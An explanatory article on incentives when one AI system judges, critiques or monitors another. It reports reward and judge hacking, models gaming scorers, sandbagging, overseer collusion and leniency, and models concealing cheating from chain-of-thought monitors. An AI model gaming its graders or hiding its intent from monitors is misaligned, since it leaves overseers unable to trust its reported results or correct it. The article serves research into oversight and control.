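# Incentives when one AI system oversees or evaluates another

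## What does it mean for one AI to oversee another, and what are its incentives?

In AI oversight of AI, one AI system grades, criticises or watches the work or conduct of another on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The system that checks is the overseer, and the system it checks is the overseen model. Both are usually large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Many can now also run commands, edit files and send messages. Models that can do this are called agents.

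Principals use AI to oversee other AI largely because there is too much for people to check. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The investigators were then unsure how far to trust one AI's account of another. That depends partly on the overseer's skill and partly on what the arrangement rewards, which differs between four common set-ups.

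### Judges, critics, debates and monitors

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This strengthens whatever tends to precede a high reward, whether or not the developer intended it. In the experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), each training step drew eight solutions to each of eight school-mathematics problems and compared every solution's reward with the average for that problem. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps.

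The reward can come from an answer key, from people comparing answers, or from a judge, which is another model that scores the answers. Researchers call the version with an AI judge reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF's aim as approximating human evaluation at much lower cost. For example, when a chatbot is learning to answer health questions, the judge checks each reply against a list, such as whether it asks about other medicines and says when to see a doctor, and the total becomes the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions under five different judges. Changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the model's scores. Developers typically train only the chatbot and keep the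 judge frozen, meaning its weights do not change.

A critic writes down what is wrong with a piece of work and leaves the verdict to a judge or a person. Suppose an assistant writes payroll software for a small firm, and a second model comments that the code pays overtime twice in any week with a public holiday. The firm's bookkeeper might never have found the error but can check the critic's claim. Often the developer just prompts an existing model to act as the critic and trains neither model. Developers can also train the critic. They might reward it for persuading a judge, or for agreeing with the gold label, which is the true answer, hidden from both the judge and the critic.

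Debate gives the critic an incentive to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge, with each trying to maximise its own chance of winning. In the paper's holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs only enough information to settle the line of argument the debaters chose, not a list of every consideration about either place. A recent version from Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human judge with a frozen AI judge weaker than the debaters, and trained a single model to play both the solver and its opponent.

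A monitor watches a model that is already at work. For example, an agent might file a company's expense claims, with access to email and the accounts, while a second model reads the log and flags any claim the agent approves without a receipt. Usually neither model is being trained at the time. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI companies now rely mainly on monitors like this to oversee the agents they run internally, and often build the monitors from their own models. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has several layers: probes on the agent's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

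An auditor does a similar job but chooses whether to look at all, much as a tax office picks which returns to open. Looking usually takes resources. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the auditor and the model it audits together. A system's role can also change. For example, a developer who uses a monitor's flags as penalties in training has turned the monitor into a judge.

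### Three meanings of "incentive"

Researchers use the word "incentives" in at least three different senses when they discuss AI systems. They apply it even to a judge model whose weights are fixed, which receives no reward, and to a chatbot, which has no use for a bonus.

Agarwal and colleagues give the narrowest definition: a model has an incentive toward a behaviour when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model consciously reasons about reward. An experimenter can show such an incentive by changing only the reward and comparing the resulting models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with a mathematics model. Training on a judge's verdicts raised the judge's approval by 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy stayed flat. When the same algorithm and data were used with a reward for matching the true answer,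 the judge's over-approval hardly changed and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflated approval came from the judge's reward. By this definition, a frozen judge has no incentives during the run, because nothing updates it.

The word can also refer to feedback that a model reads and adapts to within a single task. A coding agent runs its program, reads that a test failed and rewrites the program, all with the same weights. If the test itself is wrong, the rewrite may pass the test but make the program wrong. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several rounds, deliberately supplied faulty tests and found that even the latest models remained sensitive to them, a result it calls in-context reward hacking. Such feedback also matters for monitoring, because an agent that reads why a monitor blocked one command can try another route minutes later, with no training in between.

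A model also carries preferences from earlier training. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) offer two readings of "preferences". On the literal reading, they are the training rewards, although pretraining and later adjustment have mixed these so thoroughly that the designer cannot say what the model is optimising for. On the looser reading, "preference" is shorthand for coherent behaviour, meaning choices stable enough to describe as if the model were maximising something. On either reading, the evidence has to come from the model's choices across many situations, including ones unlike its training tasks.

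These three things are distinct, though loose talk about models that "want" approval often conflates them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among possible motives, explains why they differ. If a coding agent's reward rises whenever tests pass, including faulty tests, three kinds of model will exploit the faulty tests: one that seeks reward for its own sake, one that wants long-term influence and must score well to be deployed, and one that has only a bundle of habits such as "make the tests pass". Their training records look the same, but they may behave differently in deployment, which is the main point of a follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. One way to distinguish the motives is to credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, while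 a model that cares about keeping its influence should refuse, since accepting would prompt the developers to train the tendency away.

The inference fails in the other direction as well. A reward can favour a trick that never appears, because the model never tried it during training and the algorithm had nothing to strengthen. The same essay suggests that many current models finish training without having tried such tricks. A model that bends its code to fit a wrong test may only be taking its instructions literally, which reveals little about its wider preferences or how further training would change it.

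### A small game

Game theory can help work out what a set of rewards leads to, provided we define what the numbers represent. The numbers in the table below are invented and could represent either training rewards or settled preferences. The arithmetic is the same either way, but each interpretation would need different evidence to support the numbers.

The overseen model either does the work or fakes it. The overseer either checks and reports what it finds, or passes the work unchecked. The principal makes no move and simply gains 3 from real work and 0 from faked work. (A fuller table would charge the principal extra for faked work that slips through.)

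| Overseen model | Overseer | Principal | Overseer's payoff | Overseen model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Reports | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Works | Passes unchecked | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fakes | Reports | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fakes | Passes unchecked | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The top row is an equilibrium because the model would drop from 2 to 0 if it switched to faking, and the overseer would drop from 2 to 1 if it stopped checking. In every other row, at least one player would gain by switching. In the bottom row, for example, the overseer would gain by starting to check. These payoffs therefore lead to honest work and honest reports, even though neither player's payoff includes the principal's interest.

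If the model's fakes become good enough to fool the overseer, its payoff for faking under an honest check rises from 0 to 3. Faking then has a payoff of 3 whatever the overseer does, and the overseer still does better by checking. In the only equilibrium, the model fakes its work and the overseer checks it honestly and approves it. This is **one-sided gaming**: the model gains and the principal loses, even though the overseer has done its job as well as it can. When the model learns to do this by training on a judge's scores, researchers call it judge hacking. A frozen judge makes no strategic choices, so the game reduces to one player searching for weak spots in a fixed rule.

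If we restore the 0 and instead raise the overseer's payoff for passing faked work from 0 to 3, the top row is still an equilibrium, but the bottom row becomes one too. Both players get 3 there, compared with 2 each for honesty. The bottom row is now an example of **collusion**, a joint pattern in which overseer and overseen both do better by defeating the check. A developer might create this incentive by accident, for example by rewarding the pair whenever their joint output ships. Collusion requires no messages or intent, but here the two must arrive at it together, because a model that fakes while the overseer is still checking gets 0.

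The last case uses the original table but lowers the overseer's payoff for reporting faked work from 2 to 0. The overseer now gets 0 whether it reports a fake or passes it. The bottom row becomes an equilibrium again, though a weak one, and the overseer ends up with less than the 2 it would have had in the top row. This is **leniency without any gain**. The payoffs give the overseer no reason to prefer passing a fake over reporting it, or the reverse, so something outside the table has to settle the matter, such as an agreeable habit left over from earlier training. METR's investigators may have seen something similar. They reported, in a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, that the model GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing, and nothing in their account suggests that it stood to gain by doing so.

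Collusion and leniency can leave the same record of approved bad work. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to vary the overseer's reward for approving work and see whether its approvals change. If the overseer got 0 for checking honest work, the table would have no stable outcome. The overseer would stop checking, the model would start faking, the overseer would resume checking, and the cycle would repeat. Agarwal and colleagues study roughly this problem.

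In a zero-sum game, each player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The game in the table is not zero-sum, so the players could collude and both move from 2 to 3. Debate prevents the debaters from both gaining in this way. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the judge votes eight times on each solution, and if six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and its critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum, with the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. However, this sum does not include outcomes for the judge or the principal, and two players with strictly opposed rewards can each still try to win by misleading the judge.

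### Two ways for an overseer to be wrong

An overseer can pass bad work (a wrong acceptance) or flag good work (a false alarm). Wang gives an example of a wrong acceptance. A problem asked how many pictures three children drew in total, and the model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge roughly five times the model's size accepted the answer.

In this literature, "false positive" can mean either of two opposite errors. Wang and Zhou use it for a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Agarwal and colleagues, like Hall and Thompson, use it for sound work or harmless conduct that the auditor flags. Both uses make sense, since a judge is looking for correct answers and an auditor is looking for faults. A "low false-positive rate" can therefore mean either that few errors are missed or that there are few needless alarms.

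A single overall figure is also not enough to assess a judge. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge rejects 12 of the correct answers and accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones, the judge's pass rate is 60%. That matches the model's true accuracy, even though 24 of the verdicts are wrong. When misconduct is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the auditor catches most of the misconduct. Hall and Thompson found that when they let AI auditors flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best caught nearly all cheating on tasks and around 80% of sandbagging, which is deliberately hiding an ability. At those rates, an auditor checking 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain sandbagging, would catch 80, miss 20 and raise 495 false alarms, so about six in seven of its flags would be wrong.

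It is up to the principal to decide how much each error matters. In a toy example, Agarwal and colleagues assign a value of −1.0 to missing a wrong answer and −0.3 to raising a needless flag, though they treat the numbers mainly as a ranking. Training favors one error over the other, depending on what it rewards. A model rewarded for the judge's approval gains when the judge accepts a wrong answer and loses when the judge rejects a right one. The reverse is true for a critic rewarded for the judge's disapproval. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on their critic's length in early trials, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, which must have included many that the solver had got right.

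## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a fixed AI judge?

AI verdicts became a training reward in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model a list of written principles, asked it which of two answers followed them better, and trained on those comparisons in place of human ratings of harmfulness. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model wrote the answers, scored them and learned from its own scores. According to Zhou, the methods that grew out of this work assume that a model's verdict on an answer is a usable stand-in for whether the answer is right.

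A judge can meet that standard when training begins and fall short of it later, even if its weights stay the same, because training changes the answers it has to judge.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge tends to accept answers that state a confident conclusion without showing any reasoning. This does no harm until the model in training happens to write one. Each time the judge accepts such an answer, the model learns to write more of them in later batches, and these are rewarded too.

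Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict where this process would start. They multiplied how often a model produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time leads to about five undeserved rewards a step. A flaw that the judge always accepts, but that appears in only one in 10,000 answers, leads to one every 39 steps or so.

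A small mathematics model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A developer who lists a judge's weak spots therefore also needs to know which ones the model is likely to stumble on. The experimenters had to plant these flaws by fine-tuning, because the original model had produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. In control runs without planting, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

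Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which follows from how the algorithm works. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem, then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. An accepted answer gets a push of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted out of eight, but about 0.35 if seven are accepted. On a problem the model rarely solves, a wrong answer that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded, so it gets the large push.

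A judge's errors are much less dangerous when the model cannot cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% under clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they flipped only 30%. By contrast, when a checker in another study wrongly rewarded answers containing a particular keyword, accuracy ended below 1%, compared with 86% under a correct checker.

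### The gap between approval and accuracy

A little arithmetic shows how far a judge's approval can drift from the truth. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *w* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so its pass rate *p* is:

p = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)w

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

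p − a = (1 − a)w − af

Since *w* cannot exceed 1 and *f* cannot be less than 0, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy only by passing wrong answers, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

Zhou measured these quantities on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each training question, then judged its own answers without an answer key. The algorithm paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and shifted the model toward the accepted one. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other questions, using gold labels. The model had to answer in a terse format that suppressed its reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 0.2 and left many wrong answers to study.

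The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Judging by the error rates from one of the three runs, the whole rise came from wrong answers. Before training, 209 of every 1,000 answers were right, and the judge passed 716 answers, of which 201 were right and 515 were wrong. After training, about 202 were right, and the judge passed 918, of which 195 were right and 723 were wrong. Averaged over the three runs, it passed 938 after training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from 0.51 to 0.74, close to the maximum of about 0.80 possible at that accuracy. More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers.

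Since the model was judging itself, its judge changed during training. Zhou therefore also scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. That copy's wrong acceptance rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than before, so added length does not explain the rise. Zhou's gold-label control links this change to the judge's reward.

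The gap was much smaller where the model was usually right, as the formula predicts:

| Zhou's setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, terse answers | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 8B model, terse answers | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 4B model, full reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

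The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few of them.

The ceiling can also rise during training if accuracy falls. Zhou calculates it from starting accuracy, which works because accuracy barely changed in those runs. In one of Wang's experiments, a model's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while its judge came to accept almost everything. The gap reached 0.98, above the ceiling of 0.67 that the starting accuracy would have given.

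### Second opinions and panels

Asking a second judge may not be enough to catch the errors of a model that has learned to fool the first. Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training, and they accepted a larger share than they had before the model was trained. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

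Zhou also tried a panel that passed an answer only if the original Qwen judge, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. In the same run, this panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. The average after training across three runs was 65%. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but their errors had been unrelated, the panel would have passed about 24% before training and 47% after. Overlapping errors therefore account for much of the panel's weakness at the start. By the end, more of the weakness came from each judge accepting many wrong answers on its own.

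According to Zhou, all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them. Changing the voting rule does not help as long as an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, averages and unanimity all meet this condition. Using the unanimous panel as the training reward raised its wrong acceptance rate from 41% to 73%, and that of a judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

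The shared scale is a simplification that Wang's results only partly fit. Wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges with 3 or 7 billion parameters also fooled a Llama judge to some extent, but those that had fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly fooled it. Wang checked for signs that the weaker judges were simply missing more arithmetic errors and found none.

Panels may still be useful for grading a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a panel of smaller judges outperformed a single large one, and they propose using the judges' disagreement as part of the training reward. But disagreement can expose a wrong answer only if at least one judge objects to it, and Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading judges together provide only about two effective votes.

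### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful did little. When Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the verdict as an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge was the same model and could see the trained model's answer throughout. Both figures come from a sample of 128 questions.

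A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its wrong acceptance rate is at most 1 minus its own accuracy on those problems. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of them, so its rate should have been at most about 7%. Under the "solve it yourself" instruction, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the answer shown to the judge must have influenced its own solution, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

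Zhou then hid the model's answer from the judge and used the match as the training reward. This stopped the inflation, with the judge accepting none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed essentially flat, so the model did not get better at mathematics.

These conditions were favourable because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the trained model got about 20% right in its terse format. A developer with such a good solver could almost write an answer key. In a harder test, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and let a judge choose among them. When the small model acted as its own judge, it overstated the success rate of the chosen programs by 0.588. Committing to its own solution first raised the overstatement to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first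 cut the overstatement from 0.378 to 0.227, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did about as well. The remedy therefore fails when the judge cannot do the task, which is a common reason for worrying about the judge. It also requires a single correct answer to match against, which a treatment plan or an essay does not have.

A few gold labels may help where the judge is weak. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small judge that had the true answer to every problem and still gave rising scores to a model whose accuracy had already peaked. That judge rated correctness from 1 to 5, so a persuasive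 answer could inflate the score, which cannot happen with Zhou's exact match.

### Does a better judge slow the hacking?

In Kenton and colleagues' judge-only baseline, reward rose as accuracy fell. They wrote that this problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the model in training. On this view, how quickly the problem worsens depends on the gap in ability between the two. Alternatively, the judge's own quality might matter most, whatever model it is judging. Wang tried to separate these explanations by testing 12 pairings of a trained model and a frozen judge, some with similar gaps but different judges. The trained models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion.

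Training against a judge did not detectably improve accuracy in any pairing. The largest gain at any checkpoint, averaged over runs, was under 0.04. When Wang used gold labels as the reward instead, the larger model gained 0.054, so the judge's reward had probably limited its improvement. The smaller model gained 0.022, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve detectably with the judge may have had other causes.

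A developer watching the training logs could easily have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the models' training attempts rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47. In the cases Wang checked, this happened mostly because the model's random attempts were clustering around its most likely answer, which was correct no more often than before.

Wang measured each judge's initial quality by the chance that it would score a random right answer above a random wrong one. Hacking depth was the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the gap between its starting rate and 100%. The two correlated at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges tended to be hacked less, but the strength of this relationship is very uncertain. Against the smaller trained model, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had hacking depths of 98%,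 82% and 37%. Size was a poor predictor across developers, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had depths of 37%, 67% and 85%. Even the best of these three ended up accepting 47% of wrong answers, compared with 16% at the start.

The evidence on how soon hacking starts is weaker. In one comparison chosen in advance, the smaller model faced a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger model faced a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's advantage over the trained model was greater in the first pairing, so under the gap explanation, hacking should have started no sooner there. It started about 3.5 times sooner, after roughly 26 steps instead of 90. A second comparison found a difference in the same direction. Across all 12 pairings, however, neither the judge's quality nor the gap had a correlation with how soon hacking started that Wang could distinguish from zero.

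Wang's design also provides little evidence about the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. It also came from a different model family, which makes its result hard to interpret. It is still unknown whether a large gap between model and judge speeds up hacking when the judge is the weaker of the two.

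### Larger models and other subjects

Zhou's and Wang's experiments trained models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics, and Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Training also did not always lead models to exploit a weakness. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with a Gemma model, two of the five runs showed no inflation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to get coding models to learn to exploit faulty checks. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

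*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in medicine and science, with trained models of up to 32 billion parameters. A judge marked each answer against a checklist, and three stronger models checked its marks. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the item asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, but it was still unclear whether training improved the answers. They had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, so strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the checklist and the original model when they did not. Since the three checkers were also AI models, they may all have missed the same errors.

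Models can still learn to deceive judges that reason before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against such judges scored well with a stronger judge, partly by learning to write answers that deceived it and other judges. Judge hacking can also arise by accident. In an unrelated project described in *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a model came to format its answers with headings, bullet points and bold text in a style that led GPT-4o to mark wrong answers correct. The researchers did not see this behavior again after they switched to a simpler judge.

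Developers have reported similar behaviour in their largest models. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In a later review, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments (tasks together with their scoring) for problems that included exploitable rewards. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about them. The report covers all kinds of graders, so it is unclear how many of these problems came from AI judges.

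A model might also learn to work out what any grader rewards, which would carry over to graders it has never encountered. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than an earlier version's did. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when that grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

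Finished models vary widely in how often they game their scoring. In December, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported results from tests by the safety company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tampered with scorers or took forbidden shortcuts in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. A low rate in a released model does not show how often its developer had to correct such behaviour during training.

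## What happens when a model is trained or deployed under an AI monitor?

A judge's score is a reward from the start, whereas a monitor's alarm becomes one only if the developer trains on it. The developer can instead have people read the flagged runs, then repair a faulty task, change the training data or discard the model. These two uses can produce very different models even if they start with the same monitor and alarms.

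### Alarms as a measurement and as a penalty

Suppose a coding model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and cheats in 20 of them by making the tests pass without solving the task. The monitor flags 15 of the cheats and none of the honest attempts. If the developer has tried the monitor on known cases and found that it catches 75% of cheats, dividing 15 by 0.75 gives a good estimate of the true number, 20.

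Now the developer subtracts points from every flagged attempt and keeps training. Afterwards the monitor flags nothing, but the model still cheats in 10 of every 100 attempts, half as many as before. The monitor misses all 10 of these cheats, up from 5 before the penalty. The old estimate would now put cheating at zero, because it assumes the monitor catches 75% of cheats, but training has reduced that rate to zero.

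This happens because the penalty applies to neither honest attempts nor unnoticed cheats, so training makes both more common. If training only removed the 15 flagged attempts and scaled up the rest in proportion, the 80 honest attempts and 5 missed cheats would become about 94 and 6. For missed cheats to reach 10, they must also increase relative to honest attempts. The task reward would cause this, because a missed cheat always earns the points for passing the tests, while an honest attempt sometimes fails.

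More generally, let *c* be the share of attempts that cheat, *d* the share of cheats the monitor catches, and *f* the share of other attempts it flags by mistake. The alarm rate *q* is then:

q = cd + (1 − c)f

The value of *q* can fall because the model cheats less or because the monitor catches a smaller share of the cheating. The developer cannot tell which from the alarms alone and needs a separate measure of cheating, such as a set of tests the model never sees.

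Using alarms only as a measurement does not remove the problem entirely. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the fewest alarms also favours a version that the monitor misreads. This pressure is weaker than that of a penalty, because the developer chooses once among ten versions, while a penalty acts on every flagged attempt throughout the run.

### Training against a monitor of written reasoning

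Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text often reveals a plan to cheat that would be hard to spot in the finished work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested how useful it is to a monitor. They had GPT-4o watch a stronger reasoning model work on coding tasks whose tests that model could pass by cheating. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs.

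The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. With a modest amount of this training, the models cheated less and solved more tasks properly. With too much, they stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning but still cheated at what the paper calls a "significant rate". A developer relying only on the monitor would have judged the training successful in both cases.

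Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, rewarding it for passing visible tests while escaping a monitor that read its reasoning. They used hidden tests to check which programs worked. In the version of the model they chose to study, 86.3% of the programs were cheats, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. They chose that version because it cheated often and concealed it, so these figures describe a severe case rather than a typical one.

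The purpose of the experiment was to see whether further training could undo the damage without using a monitor at all. Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model when its reasoning helped to predict its output. For each problem, the model made several attempts. The algorithm then compared how probable a program was after its own reasoning with how probable it was, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts:

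reward = log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability)

The result is divided by the program's length. In an invented example with four attempts, a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward before dividing by length is about 1.07. If the reasoning is so vague that the program is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero.

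A model could also raise this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage that, the full method limits how far the model can change the program it writes after a given piece of reasoning. The table compares the results with and without the limit. Its last column is approximate because it is calculated from the other three with the formula for *q*.

| Anwar and colleagues' model | Programs that cheat | Cheats caught | Other programs flagged | All programs flagged |
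|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2% |
| Repaired, with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 13% |
| Repaired, without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 24% |

With the limit, alarms rose about eightfold while cheating fell by more than two-thirds. A developer who judged behavior by the alarm rate would have concluded that the limit had made the model behave worse.

Removing the limit appears to give better results in the first two columns, but only about a quarter of the flags would then be real cheats. Without the limit, the model also solved 20.7% of the problems properly, compared with 48.6% with it. Even with the full method, the monitor missed most of the remaining cheats.

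The repair never penalised cheating. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways such training can make a model easier to monitor: the model can reveal what it was already doing, or replace that behaviour with something else. Cheating fell sharply, so much of the change here was replacement. They also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to produce reasoning that only looks open.

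### How much pressure does it take?

Both experiments deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning. Developers have also done this by accident, and those cases give some idea of whether small amounts of pressure matter.

OpenAI has a policy against grading its models' reasoning during training. In May 2026 it reported that a new automated check had found violations in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from its reasoning), but could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during the training of Mythos,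 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI mainly argued that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the scores the graders gave, and that the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed roughly constant through the affected training. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it examined did not change. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

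The remaining concern is that an average would hide rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of those and the grader marked it down, that would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives 150, which is a multiplication error). If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, about 150 million tokens would still have trained the model not to mention such goals. Its monitorability score might not change, because its reasoning would be as informative as before on every other subject.

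The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this had happened, and OpenAI staff thought this particular scenario unlikely. If it did happen, a monitor would probably still detect the model reasoning about a harmful action, but the developer would know less about what the model was inclined to do.

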